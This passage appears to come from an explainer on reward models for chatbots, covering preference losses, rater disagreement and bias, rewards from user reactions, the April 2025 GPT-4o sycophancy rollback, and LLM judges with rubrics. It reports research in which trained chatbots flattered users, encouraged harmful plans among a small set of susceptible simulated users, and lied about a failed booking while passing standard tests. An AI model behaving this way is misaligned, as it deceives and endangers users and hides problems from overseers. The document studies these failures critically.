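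If raters always prefer A to B, the loss keeps falling however large the gap between their scores becomes. This is one reason reward models overfit easily. When Ouyang and colleagues shuffled all the pairs from their rankings into one dataset, the model overfitted in a single pass, because each response appeared in up to eight pairs. They fixed this by processing all the pairs from a prompt together and averaging their losses. Wang and colleagues also make only one pass through their data.

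### What a score means

Adding 100 to both scores leaves the gap, the predicted probability and the loss unchanged, so the data don't determine the absolute level of a score. Raters compare only responses to the same prompt, so the level could also differ from prompt to prompt. A reply with a score of 1.5 may be excellent, or it may be the better of two poor ones. Ouyang and colleagues shifted the scores so that contractors' example answers averaged 0, but this zero point is a convention.

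For the same reason, scores from different reward models are not comparable. One model may give the two replies 1.5 and 0.5 while another gives them −7 and −8, yet both models make identical predictions. If one paper reports an average reward of 3.2 and another reports 2.1 from a different reward model, readers cannot tell from these numbers which chatbot is better.

The gap between two responses' rewards is a little more comparable across reward models than the rewards themselves, but it still depends on the raters. If 73% of a hurried group prefer response A to response B, the fitted gap is 1, whereas if 95% of a more careful group prefer A, the gap for the same two responses is about 2.9. A chatbot trained with the careful group's reward model and the same β would move much further from its reference model.

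Within one reward model, the gap between two responses' scores can accurately predict how likely raters are to prefer one over the other. Bai and colleagues checked this on comparisons they had held back from training. A model trained only on helpfulness data was right about as often as its gaps predicted, and one trained on both helpfulness and harmlessness data was right slightly more often than predicted. The researchers calculate that one point of reward equals about 174 points on the Elo scale used in chess. They trust the predictions only within the range of scores they tested, and report that the predictions become unreliable when training pushes a chatbot's scores much higher.

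### What a single score leaves out

In the Bradley–Terry model, one response always wins, so ties are not possible. Anthropic's raters could express a weak preference, but Bai and colleagues dropped the comparisons where the preference was weakest. Wang and colleagues publish their ties but leave them out of reward-model training. This loses useful information, because a tie counted as half a win for each side would pull the two scores together. Without ties, the reward model gets no examples of equally good responses and may give such responses different scores by accident. The training algorithm would then act on that difference, and GRPO could magnify it.

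The basic loss also discards the strength of each preference, since "much better" and "slightly better" become the same label. Anthropic recorded preference strength but gave equal weight to all the comparisons it kept. Wang and colleagues use a scaled loss, which multiplies each pair's loss by the strength of the preference, from 1 to 3. One "much better" pair counts as much as three "slightly better" pairs.

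A single score per reply also can't represent a cycle of preferences. Suppose three raters compare replies A, B and C. The first ranks them A, B, C, the second B, C, A, and the third C, A, B. Each rater is consistent, yet two of the three prefer A to B, two prefer B to C, and two prefer C to A. No three scores can match all of these majorities. The best fit gives the replies equal scores and predicts an even split for every pair. A model that reads both responses at once and outputs only a preference could represent the cycle. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reward Models* (Zhong, Shen and colleagues, 2025) includes models that take pairs as input among its types. However, most of the algorithms described earlier need a number for each response.

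For a chatbot with many users, the most serious omission is that raters can disagree without any of them being mistaken. Suppose 60% of raters strongly prefer that the student's email question be answered with a two-line draft, and 40% strongly prefer an explanation of how to approach the professor. The reward model is trained only on the comparison results, in which the short draft wins 60% of the time. It therefore fits a gap of ln(0.6/0.4) ≈ 0.41, which represents a mild preference for the draft that none of the raters holds. It would fit the same gap if every rater were nearly indifferent and chose the draft six times out of ten.

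Reinforcement learning then greatly amplifies the mild preference. If the reference model gives the two replies equal probability and β is 0.1, the optimal policy favours the short draft by odds of e^(0.41/0.1), or about 58 to 1. It writes that draft more than 98% of the time, so the 40% who prefer the other reply almost never get it. The policy would reproduce the 60/40 split only at β = 1.

Cleaning the data can hide disagreement between raters even earlier. For each pair of responses, Wang and colleagues keep the three judgements that agree most and discard the pair if those three are still far apart. If five raters split three to two, each calling their favourite "better", they keep the three matching judgements and drop the other two, so the dataset records a clear preference. If only three people rated the pair and split two to one, they would discard the pair.

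### How often raters agree

Two people choosing at random between two responses would agree half the time, and actual raters agree only somewhat more often. *Learning to summarize from human feedback* (Stiennon, Ouyang and colleagues, 2020), an OpenAI study in which people compared summaries, gives the most detailed figures. The table shows them alongside figures for the two chatbot datasets from 2022.

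| Study | Whose choices | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| Stiennon and colleagues | Raters with one another | 72% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, hardest pairs | about 65% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, easiest pairs | about 80% |
| Stiennon and colleagues | Researchers, after discussing the pairs | about 95% |
| Ouyang and colleagues | Screened raters with one another | 72.6% |
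| Ouyang and colleagues | Unscreened raters with one another | 77.3% |
| Bai and colleagues | Crowdworkers with researchers | about 63% |

Agreement rates depend heavily on which pairs people see. Two samples from the same model are hard to tell apart, so the 63% could reflect closer pairs as well as more careless raters. At OpenAI, unscreened raters agreed more often than screened ones.

HelpSteer3 reports a much higher figure of 0.89, but this is a weighted kappa, which is 0 for chance agreement and 1 for perfect agreement. It penalises large disagreements much more than small ones. Wang and colleagues also calculated it after removing outlying judgements and the pairs with the most disagreement. It therefore describes the cleaned dataset, not the rate at which experts agree about chatbot responses.

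Agreement among raters limits how accurate a reward model can appear. OpenAI's reward models predicted the choices of the raters who supplied their training data 72.4% of the time, almost exactly as often as those raters agreed with one another. For raters whose data was not used in training, accuracy fell only to 69.6%. By this measure, most of the models' errors are on cases where people also disagree.

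Agreement rates can't show why raters disagree. If one answer is right and every rater independently misses it 16% of the time, two raters agree in about 73% of cases (0.84² + 0.16²). If 16% of raters consistently prefer the other kind of answer, two random raters agree at the same rate. Adding raters per pair will find the right answer in the first case, but in the second it will only outvote the minority more reliably. Stiennon and colleagues found that taking the majority of three raters increased agreement with the researchers from 72% to 77%, which fits either explanation. The 95% agreement after discussion suggests that many of their disagreements were oversights, although colleagues may also give way to one another in discussion. Most of the InstructGPT comparisons had a single rater, so the data can't show where that group was divided.

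### What raters reward too much

Averaging more ratings does not correct mistakes that most raters share. Hosking and colleagues looked for such mistakes with two separate groups of crowdworkers. One group rated the overall quality of 900 outputs, mainly from four language models, from 1 to 5. The other marked which of ten kinds of error each output contained. A regression then estimated how much each kind of error lowered the quality score. Refusing to answer lowered it most, while factual errors and misstatements of what the request had said lowered it much less. Crowdworkers also agreed least about factual errors, which are harder to spot than refusals. The agreement score was 0.64 for factual errors and 0.94 for refusals, where 1 is perfect agreement.

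In a second experiment, the researchers gave the models hidden instructions to answer either cautiously or with authority. Crowdworkers marked the errors, and the researchers checked 300 examples of each error type themselves. The crowdworkers missed many factual errors, more in assertive responses and fewer in cautious ones. They also thought cautious responses contained more factual errors than ordinary ones, while the researchers found fewer. The researchers' marks are not neutral, since they knew what they were looking for, but strictness alone can't easily explain why the two groups disagreed about which responses had more errors.

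Assertiveness also had a correlation of 0.68 with overall quality scores, but this is weaker evidence of bias because better answers may sound more confident. The study also found some evidence that training passes the bias on. Llama 2 13B, which Meta had trained with a large amount of human preference data, sounded more assertive than other models with the same quality rating. This evidence is preliminary because it comes from one model, which differed from the others in many other ways.

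Bai and colleagues saw something similar in a reward model that chose correctly in 86% of a set of test comparisons. In its three most confident mistakes, it scored a thorough, sophisticated but misleading answer higher than an admission of ignorance. Instructions can also tilt raters the other way, toward hedging. OpenAI had asked its raters to reward humility about uncertain matters, and Ouyang and colleagues suspect this is partly why InstructGPT sometimes hedged absurdly. When a user asked what happens if you fire a cannonball at a pumpkin at high speed, it replied that there was no way to predict the result accurately.

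Raters also favour answers that agree with them. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma, Tong and colleagues, 2023) analysed 15,000 comparisons from Anthropic's helpfulness data. A language model described how the responses in each pair differed, for example in truthfulness, friendliness and fit with the user's beliefs, and a regression estimated how each difference affected the rater's choice. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors of that choice. In this data, the same person wrote the prompts and chose between the responses, which may have made the bias worse. Lambert lists as an open question whether different people should do the two jobs.

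Instructions to raters don't always remove biases from their ratings or from reward models. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, length should rarely affect the preference. Wang and colleagues tested the resulting reward models on pairs in which one response was correct and the other contained a planted error. The model trained on the English data preferred the correct response 84.6% of the time when both were short, but only 59.8% of the time when the wrong one was long. A chatbot in training could exploit this weakness. For a model trained on the multilingual data, accuracy fell only from 84.7% to 78.3%.

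### Experts, separate qualities and personal rewards

Wang and colleagues point out that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI still hire specialist raters, although these companies have the strongest language models available to do the rating. Their own results only partly support using experts to catch factual errors that would otherwise be missed. Reward models trained on selected parts of HelpSteer3 scored about five points higher on two public benchmarks than one trained on its predecessor, HelpSteer2-Preference. But a model trained on all of HelpSteer3, which is more than four times as large as HelpSteer2-Preference, scored only slightly higher than the earlier one (78.5% against 77.3% on one benchmark, 68.9% against 68.6% on the other).

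Even with expert raters, researchers need to decide clearly what to reward. A reward model trained only on the software engineers' judgements of code scored 54.8% at telling correct from incorrect programs on one of the benchmarks, where guessing would score 50%. The researchers' explanation is that they had asked the engineers to consider comments and coding style as well as correctness, while the benchmark tests only correctness.

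Rating qualities separately could stop a confident tone from making up for a false claim. Zhong and colleagues describe reward models that output several scores, sometimes with an extra component that selects which ones matter for a given prompt. This works only if raters can judge each quality separately, which crowdworkers in a study by Hosking and colleagues had trouble doing. As an attention check, the researchers included responses to a different prompt. The workers correctly marked these as irrelevant, but their bad overall impression also led them to mark the responses as less factual, although the instructions told them to judge facts regardless of the request. Hosking and colleagues think that precise instructions, examples and trained raters would reduce the problem.

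Neither remedy helps the 40% who wanted an explanation. To help them, the reward has to depend on the user as well as the prompt and response, as r(x, y, u) instead of r(x, y). In the email example, the reward model would then learn two large gaps in opposite directions, and a chatbot given the user's type could satisfy both groups. Ouyang and colleagues proposed a similar idea in 2022, with models that adapt to the preferences of particular groups. Zhong and colleagues mention a reward model that takes an additional instruction specifying which domain's preferences to apply, and a description of the user could go in the same place.

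Personal rewards need far more data than a single shared reward, because the comparisons must also capture how users differ, and most individuals will supply only a few. Ouyang and colleagues also warn that a model adapted to one group can still affect people outside it, so someone must still decide whose preferences count. If a user likes to be agreed with, a reward fitted to that user alone will give higher scores to responses that agree, just as it would to short emails if the user preferred them.

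## Can users' own reactions serve as the reward?

Chatbot users leave a record of some of their judgements when they press thumbs-up, ask for a different answer, reply at once or never come back. Companies can collect these signals at almost no cost, and they cover whatever people ask about, including the medical, legal and financial questions that HelpSteer3's raters skipped. The 2019 rewards based on users' laughter and sentiment drew on about 14,000 exchanges, whereas a popular chatbot now produces millions a day.

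### From a reaction to a label

To train a reward model on users' reactions, developers first label each response 1 or 0 based on the reaction that followed it. Chai Research, which runs an app for chatting with fictional characters, used several of the labels below, as Irvine, Boubert and colleagues describe in *Rewarding Chatbots for Real-World Engagement with Millions of Users* (2023).

| Signal | Label | How it can mislead |
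|---|---|---|
| Thumbs-up or thumbs-down | 1 or 0 | Most users press neither |
| Heart or other emoji | 1 if the user left one, otherwise 0 | A 0 can mean dislike or indifference |
| Request for another answer | 0 for the replaced response, 1 for the rest | Some users are only curious about alternatives |
| Conversation length | 1 if the user sends at least a set number of further messages | People also write again when an answer was wrong, and stop when it was right |
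| Star rating | 1 if the rating reaches a set number of stars | Ratings may bunch at the top |
| Return visit | 1 if the user comes back within a set period | One outcome has to stand for many responses |

The reward model then learns to predict the label. It outputs a probability p that the user will react, and its loss is −log p if the user reacts and −log(1 − p) if not. When p is 0.2, the loss is about 1.61 if the user reacts and 0.22 if not.

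Unlike the two responses in a preference pair, the responses that users label come from different conversations, so a thumbs-up may reflect the topic, the user's mood or an earlier reply. *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025) tested how much this matters by keeping one random response from each pair in Anthropic's helpfulness comparisons and labelling it 1 if the rater had chosen it and 0 if not. A reward model trained on these single responses was only about 3% less accurate at predicting preferences than one trained on the pairs. However, this test was easier than learning from real user feedback, because each label still came from a rater who had read both responses, and every rater gave an answer.

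### Who reacts

Most users of a real chatbot don't react to its messages. At Meta, where Han and colleagues work, about 0.1% of the Meta AI chatbot's messages received a Love reaction, a heart that users can add to a message. Users left these hearts mostly in conversations about companionship, recommendations and personal writing, often as a friendly way to end the conversation.

A small sample of feedback wouldn't be a big problem if it were random. But suppose 800 of 1,000 responses satisfy the user, and 1% of satisfied users and 10% of dissatisfied users press a feedback button. The company receives 8 thumbs-up and 20 thumbs-down, so only 29% of the feedback is positive, although 80% of the responses satisfied the user.

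A small number of thumbs-up can mean that few users were satisfied or that satisfied users rarely click, and researchers can't tell which from the feedback alone. In *Correcting Selection Bias in Sparse User Feedback*, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) cite an example from their own earlier publication, a deployed system in which 34% of the feedback was positive while the estimated true quality was 83%. They then simulated biased feedback on a public dataset, using GPT-4's scores as the true quality. The plain average of the feedback was off by 25 to 43 percentage points. A statistical correction reduced the error to between 4 and 13 points, but only when the researchers supplied rough figures for how often satisfied users click and how much more often dissatisfied ones do. Without those figures, the error was still 22 to 33 points.

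A reward can still work with some bias in users' reactions, because it only has to rank responses to the same prompt. If every user were equally reluctant to react, the better response would still get more hearts. But reluctance varies with the person and the subject, so a model trained on hearts gets far more examples of what makes a comforting message popular than of what makes a tax explanation clear.

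### Rewarding conversations that last

Irvine and colleagues wanted to make chatbots more engaging, and measured engagement by the length of conversations and whether users came back. Their chatbot was GPT-J, an open model with 6 billion parameters, fine-tuned on novels. They used best-of-N instead of reinforcement learning. The chatbot generated four responses to each message, and the user saw the one that a small reward model scored highest.

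In a 30-day live test, the researchers compared a chatbot using each of three reward models with the same chatbot using none. Each group had at least 10,000 new users.

| What the reward model predicted | Conversation length | Users still active on day 30 |
|---|---|---|
| The user continues the conversation | +23.6% | +12.1% |
| The user doesn't ask for another answer | +3.6% | +24.7% |
| Both | +16.8% | +30.3% |

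These are relative changes, so +30.3% would mean that 13 users out of 100 remain instead of 10. The reward for continuing produced the longest conversations but the smallest gain in returning users, so conversation length may be a poor proxy even for the company's own goal.

Other experiments in the paper lengthened conversations more. The abstract reports increases of up to 70%, but the largest in the tables is 51%, and the text still has a placeholder "X" in place of some results. Star ratings were less useful as labels. Users gave the top score of four stars to 84% of the responses they rated, and a reward model trained to predict four stars lengthened conversations by only 1.2%, which is within the margin of error. A model trained to predict three or more stars lengthened them by 9.8%, so the useful information seems to have been in the few bad ratings. Engagement also depends on more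 than what the chatbot writes, since adding one second of delay shortened conversations by 3%.

*Leveraging Implicit Feedback from Deployment Data in Dialogue* (2023) trained chatbots on several signals drawn from how users responded. Rewarding messages that got any reply at all produced the most controversial messages, possibly because they provoked people into answering. A signal that combined the length of the user's reply with the joy it expressed cut the share of controversial messages from 17% to 8.5%. Annotators preferred responses from the chatbot trained on this signal to the baseline's by 9.5 points, but the margin was 12 points for a chatbot trained on length alone.

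### Training a chatbot to be loved

Han and colleagues went further than Irvine and colleagues by training the chatbot itself on the predicted reaction. They chose the Love reaction because it was clearly positive, common enough at Meta's scale, and associated with users coming back. When the share of a new user's first-day messages with a Love reaction was ten percentage points higher, the odds that the user was still active in the second week were 8% higher, compared with 5% for thumbs-up. This is a correlation, and people who already like a chatbot may both send Love reactions and return.

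The reward model, called P[Love], was a Llama 3 model with 8 billion parameters. The researchers trained it on a million conversations, selected so that 10% ended in a Love reaction. Given one message that had received a Love reaction and one that hadn't, it scored the first higher about 85% of the time. Across ten earlier versions of Meta AI, the average P[Love] score on 10,000 fixed prompts had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in Love reactions in live tests. None of these versions had been trained on P[Love], so the correlation doesn't show how well the score predicts Love reactions for chatbots trained to increase it.

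The researchers then trained three versions of a 70-billion-parameter Llama 3 chatbot. In all three, a helpfulness reward had a weight of 0.7 and a safety reward had a weight of 0.3. Both were learned from annotators' preferences. The weight on P[Love] was 0, 0.1 or 0.3. Each reward had its own set of prompts. The chatbot learned from the best of four responses to each prompt, with a KL penalty.

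In the live test, Meta randomly assigned users to the three versions, and each version answered about a million prompts.

| | Baseline | Moderate | Aggressive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Weight on P[Love] | 0 | 0.1 | 0.3 |
| Average P[Love] score | 0.0221 | 0.0260 | 0.0293 |
| Love reactions in the live test | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Average helpfulness score | 1.53 | 1.46 | 1.28 |
| Unsafe responses to safety test prompts | 11.4% | 12.8% | 12.7% |
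| Messages containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |

The 28% rise amounts to only about three more hearts per 10,000 messages. The 9.7% figure is less certain. Its 95% confidence interval runs from under 1% to about 19%, and it would be wider if the calculation accounted for the same person sending many of the prompts.

Han and colleagues report that helpfulness fell by 4% for the moderate version and 16% for the aggressive one, but such scores have no fixed zero, so the gaps between them are more informative than the percentages. If the helpfulness model follows the Bradley–Terry formula, the aggressive version's gap of 0.25 means that an annotator would prefer the baseline's response about 56% of the time, compared with about 52% for the moderate version.

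Most visibly, the responses became more effusive and used more exclamation marks, though their length hardly changed. When a user said thanks, the baseline replied "No worries, take care!" and wished them a good day, while a higher-scoring response wished them a blessed day of "joy, love, and positivity". Love reactions rose most in role-play, relationship support and casual chat.

The chatbot also began to end conversations. In the training data, messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as others to have a heart. The aggressive version sometimes said goodbye for no reason, and when a user typed gibberish, it said goodbye again at every turn. Both versions trained on P[Love] asked about half as many follow-up questions as the baseline. Learning these habits from hearts could easily make a chatbot drive people away, which would defeat the purpose of using hearts as a signal. The live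 test counted hearts, so it doesn't show whether users came back more or less often.

P[Love] was poor at telling factual responses from false ones, and it gave low scores to justified refusals. Filtering the training data barely improved how it scored refusals, so the researchers relied on the safety reward for those. They conclude that P[Love] is mainly useful for tone and style. To address the goodbyes, they suggest that future training should count Love only when the helpfulness score is high.

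### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 24 and 25 April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the default model in ChatGPT. The updated model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. By Sunday 27 April, OpenAI could see that something was wrong, and that night it changed the model's system prompt to limit the damage. It began restoring the previous version on Monday and finished about 24 hours later.

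OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) explains how this happened. The update combined several changes, including fresher data, better use of ChatGPT's memory of past conversations, and an additional reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Each had looked beneficial when tested alone.

OpenAI is less certain about the cause. It believes that the changes together weakened its primary reward, which had been limiting sycophancy, and that the thumbs reward probably amplified the shift, since users sometimes favour agreeable answers. It had seen memory make sycophancy worse in some cases but had no evidence that it generally does. OpenAI's account doesn't describe an experiment that removed only the thumbs reward. The Love study makes the thumbs reward a more plausible cause, but OpenAI hasn't shown how much of the sycophancy it explains.

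OpenAI's checks before release are better documented. Its offline evaluations, which test a model on fixed sets of prompts, generally looked good, and the small number of users who tried the model in live tests seemed to like it. Some expert testers said that the model "felt" slightly off, and some worried about its tone, but none specifically reported sycophancy. OpenAI had no release test for sycophancy, although its staff had discussed the risk for some time. It released the model because of the favourable test results, despite the expert testers' impressions.

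Those numbers were not independent of the reward. OpenAI had trained the model to earn users' approval, and its live tests measure thumbs-up and thumbs-down among other things. Such tests can confirm that the training worked, but they can't reveal that users were approving of the wrong thing. The company also said in its first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and not fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT changes over time. A user can enjoy flattery on the first day and be tired of it, or worse off for it, a month later.

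OpenAI then changed how it approves releases. It now considers blocking a launch over behaviour problems, such as deception or an unsuitable personality, even when live tests look good. It promised to add sycophancy tests, give more weight to hands-on testing, let volunteers try some models early, and announce even small updates along with their known limitations.

The Decoder's *OpenAI's drive to make ChatGPT more agreeable left it validating user delusions* summarises a New York Times investigation, which reported that OpenAI had tuned ChatGPT to increase use. The newspaper found nearly 50 cases of people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. These cases can't establish what a particular reward contributed, but when a company trains on users' approval, some of those users may be in crisis.

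### Users who are easy to please

A chatbot might also learn to treat different users differently. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024) studied this in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, using language models to simulate users. They trained Llama 3 8B with Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which suits thumbs-up and thumbs-down data because it learns from separate good and bad examples instead of pairs. In each round, the chatbot talked to the simulated users, and the researchers updated it using the users' strongest approvals and disapprovals as labels.

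They built four settings in which a bad response could earn a good rating:

- In therapy-like conversations, users wanted support for harmful behaviour such as drug use, and the chatbot learned to encourage it.
- In booking tasks, the booking tool failed without the user seeing it. The chatbot learned to claim that it had made the booking, or to talk the user out of the trip.
- When users were unsure about trying something harmful, the chatbot learned to leave out the risks.
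- On political questions, it learned to agree strongly with whatever the user believed.

The original model did almost none of this except in the third setting, and it was already rather sycophantic on political questions. The behaviour appeared within a few rounds of training.

In the first version of the experiment, every user was susceptible to this. For the therapy setting, the researchers then made most users reward sound advice and only a minority reward encouragement. A short description of each user contained hints about which type they were, such as whether they were dependent on the therapist. Even when only 2% of users were susceptible, the chatbot learned to recognise them and encouraged their harmful plans, while still giving the others appropriate advice.

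The formula for the optimal policy shows why susceptible users get so little protection from being a small minority. The description of the user is part of the prompt x, and the best response to each prompt depends only on the rewards for that prompt. The best response to susceptible users is therefore the same whether they are 50% of the population or 2%. If they are rare, the algorithm just has fewer chances to find that response.

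A model that behaves badly with only 2% of users is also hard to detect, because it looks almost normal on average. Its scores on standard tests of sycophancy and toxicity matched the original model's. Adding safety examples to the training data, up to 75% of the total, improved the test scores but did little to change the behaviour. Before training, the researchers also had GPT-4o mini remove conversations it considered harmful. This filtering helped in some settings. In the booking task, it stopped the chatbot from lying about the booking, but the chatbot learned to steer users away from booking at all, which the filter was less likely to catch.

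Williams and colleagues did not test on real people because of cost and ethics. They designed the simulated feedback so that harmful responses could score well, and they concede that the setting with undecided users is unrealistic. The study therefore can't estimate how often deployed chatbots behave this way. It shows the behavior that training can produce if some real users give similar feedback, as seems likely. Paid raters are less exposed to targeted manipulation, since the chatbot usually has no information about the person who will rate it.

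### Narrower uses

By 2026, Meta's engineers had moved user reactions out of the main reward for at least one product. In *CharacterFlywheel*, Nie, Guan and colleagues (2026) describe 15 versions of the model behind the AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. They trained models to predict five reactions, including whether the user would reply within ten minutes, and found four reasons not to use the predictions directly in reinforcement learning.

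Users seldom give a thumbs-up to a clarifying question, even one that leads to a much better answer, so the reward models favoured long answers over questions. Users tend to react at the end of a conversation, which rewards flattery and goodbyes. The balance of positive and negative reactions differs widely between uses such as romantic role-play and image generation, so a model can predict reactions from the type of conversation without judging the response. The models also relied too much on how satisfied the user seemed in earlier turns. A model that relies on the type of conversation or on earlier satisfaction will give all responses to a prompt nearly the same score, and the small remaining differences may be mostly noise.

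Nie and colleagues took their main reward from trained annotators, who compared responses for how engaging they were. They used the predicted replies and thumbs-up only as extra scores for choosing fine-tuning examples. In week-long live tests, seven of the eight versions released to the public increased both the share of users who engaged (by up to 8.8%) and how much they engaged (by up to 19.4%). But a high score on the annotators' reward did not guarantee more engagement. Version 12 scored unusually well on one of the reward models, yet the share of users who engaged was flat and how much they engaged fell by 2.9%. Both measures track how much people use the product, not whether it benefits them.

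Users still know things that paid raters can't, such as whether the student's email to the professor worked. A heart or thumb rating conveys very little of this knowledge, so several recent projects use what people write next. *WildReward* (2026) trains a reward model on follow-up messages from WildChat, a public collection of conversations with chatbots. Much of this text contains no judgement of the response, and about 86% of the follow-ups that were neither positive nor negative were new requests. Some of the complaints were also unfair, because users objected to refusals that were correct. *Learning from Online User Feedback for Shopping Agents* (2026) found that reinforcement learning on shoppers' behaviour mainly improved what the agent recommended, while training on their stated corrections mainly improved how it answered their concerns.

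*Aligning Language Models from User Interactions* (2026) uses no reward. If the student answers a long explanation with "just give me a draft", the method shows the model this message and computes how it would have changed the probability of each token in the original response. Training then moves the model towards those revised probabilities. On WildChat conversations, this improved results on standard instruction-following tests without harming other abilities. Unlike a thumbs-down, a written correction can identify what was wrong, but it can still be mistaken. If a user insists that a true statement is false, a model that learns from the reply may learn to agree.

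## Can a language model do the judging?

A language model can read two replies to the student's question and pick one in seconds, at far less cost than a human rater. It can also score responses no person has seen, which online training requires. Researchers first used these judges to imitate raters' choices, and later had them score responses directly, often against written criteria.

### From choices to written judgements

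In *Constitutional AI* (2022), Anthropic used a language model instead of human raters to judge harmlessness. The model was given a conversation, a written principle such as an instruction to choose the less harmful response, and two responses labelled A and B. The researchers recorded the probabilities it gave to "A" and "B" as its answer, and trained a reward model to reproduce them. If the judge gave A a probability of 0.8, the reward model was trained to score A higher by ln(0.8/0.2) ≈ 1.39, and probabilities closer to 0.5 gave smaller gaps. People still wrote the principles and compared responses for helpfulness.

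Training on such judgements became known as reinforcement learning from AI feedback, or RLAIF. Google's *RLAIF vs. RLHF* (2023) applied it to summaries and helpful dialogue. The judge compared each pair of responses twice, in opposite orders, because the order can sway its choice. The researchers averaged the two results and trained a reward model on the averages. According to *Self-Rewarding Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning for Open-Ended Reasoning* (Ye, Yue and colleagues, 2025), RLAIF matched or beat RLHF in these experiments when the reward model and the policy were of similar size. Google also tried direct RLAIF, which has no reward model. Instead, the judge rates each new response from 1 to 10 during training, and the rescaled rating is the reward.

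These judges could answer with a single token, which gave them little room to work through a long response. DeepSeek's *Inference-Time Scaling for Generalist Reward Modeling* (2025) describes a generative reward model, which writes out its reasoning before giving a score. It reads a prompt and one or more responses, writes principles that suit the prompt, criticises each response, and gives each a score from 1 to 10, which a program extracts. Since the written judgement varies from sample to sample, DeepSeek can have the model judge the same responses several times and add up the scores. Eight judgements give totals between 8 and 80, which can separate two responses that would both have scored 7. Running an ordinary reward model several times doesn't help, because it returns the same number every time. The drawback of a generative reward model is that writing a full judgement for every response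 in training takes more compute.

### Marking against a rubric

A rubric is a list of explicit criteria against which a judge marks a response. Someone first writes the criteria for a prompt and gives each a weight w_k. The judge then reads the prompt, the response and a criterion, and decides whether the response meets it. Software turns each decision into a mark s_k, usually 1 for yes and 0 for no, and adds up the weighted marks:

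r(x,y) = Σ w_k · s_k(x,y)

Suppose a rubric for the student's late assignment has four criteria. Response A advises the student to apologise, say truthfully why the work is late and offer to hand it in on Friday. Response B is a polished, ready-to-send email that apologises, invents an illness and asks for "a little more time".

| Criterion | Weight | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Proposes a specific new date | 0.4 | 1 | 0 |
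| Includes an apology | 0.3 | 1 | 1 |
| Keeps the explanation honest | 0.2 | 1 | 0 |
| Gives a draft the student can send | 0.1 | 0 | 1 |
| **Reward** | | **0.9** | **0.4** |

The marks show why A won, which a reward model's score does not. They also show how much each decision affects the reward. If the judge accepted "a little more time" as a specific date, B's reward would double to 0.8, and A's advantage would shrink from 0.5 to 0.1 under RLOO but stay at 1 under GRPO. Since no criterion mentions tone, a rude version of A would still get 0.9.

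Some rubrics give faults a negative weight, and some allow marks between 0 and 1. Others replace the weighted sum, for example by counting the other criteria only if a particular one is met. If the only criterion is that the final answer matches the known one, the rubric gives the checkable reward that developers use for maths.

Language models make a fair number of mistakes as judges, even on yes-or-no criteria. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Autorubric*, had Google's Gemini 3 Flash mark university students' chemistry answers against criteria that human graders had already applied. It agreed with the graders in 78.0% of 819 cases, and in 80.7% when the prompt included five graded examples. On reports written by AI research tools, Gemini 3 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4.5 agreed with each other on 78.5% of criteria. If chat responses are about as hard to mark, another grader would typically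 dispute one or two marks on a rubric with seven or eight criteria.

### Does a rubric beat a plain score?

In *Rubrics as Rewards*, Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025) compared several ways of using the same judge. They collected about 20,000 prompts in medicine and 20,000 in science, each with a reference answer. They used OpenAI language models to turn each reference answer into a rubric, with 7.5 criteria on average, and to label each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall. In the rubric for a question about how much sodium bicarbonate to give a patient with severe acidosis, the essential criteria are using the right formula and recommending about 150 mEq over the first four hours. Interpreting one of the patient's blood values is optional.

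The researchers trained Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from Alibaba, using GRPO with 16 responses per prompt. The judge was GPT-4o mini, a small OpenAI model. Every method gave the judge the prompt and the response, but the methods differed in what else they gave it and what it returned.

| Method | What else the judge reads | What it returns | Reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct-Likert | Nothing | One rating from 1 to 10 | Rating rescaled to 0–1 |
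| Reference-Likert | The reference answer | One rating from 1 to 10 | Rating rescaled to 0–1 |
| Predefined rubric | Four general criteria, the same for every prompt | Yes or no for each | Share of criteria met |
| Explicit rubric | The prompt's own criteria | Yes or no for each | Weighted share of criteria met |
| Implicit rubric | The prompt's own criteria | One rating from 1 to 10 | Rating rescaled to 0–1 |

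The explicit method gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, pitfalls 0.9, important criteria 0.7 and optional criteria 0.3. The implicit method leaves the weighting to the judge, which avoids the need to choose these numbers but hides how the judge arrived at its rating.

The implicit rubric did best overall. Its relative gain over Direct-Likert was up to 31% on HealthBench, an OpenAI benchmark of 5,000 health conversations with criteria written by physicians, and up to 7% on GPQA-Diamond, a set of hard multiple-choice science questions. Its lead over Reference-Likert was small. The four general criteria did worse than rubrics written for each prompt.

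GPT-4o mini also graded the HealthBench responses in the evaluation, so some of the 31% may reflect habits that this judge scores highly. The GPQA gain doesn't have this weakness, because each question has a known answer.

A second experiment separates the effect of the rubric from that of the reference answer. Gunjal and colleagues trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

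| Reward | HealthBench score |
|---|---|
| Rating, no reference answer | 23.9% |
| Rating, with reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written rubric, no reference answer | 32.0% |
| Physician-written rubric | 34.8% |
| Model-written rubric, based on reference answer | 35.9% |

Giving the judge a reference answer raised the score by about eight points, and so did giving it a rubric written without one. Turning the reference answer into a rubric added another four points. Gunjal and colleagues write that even their weakest rubric method "significantly surpasses" the rating with a reference answer, but the difference between 32.0% and 31.7% is too small to support this. Elsewhere in the paper, a run that appears to use the same setup as the 35.9% run scores 37.2%, so differences of about a point may be due to chance.

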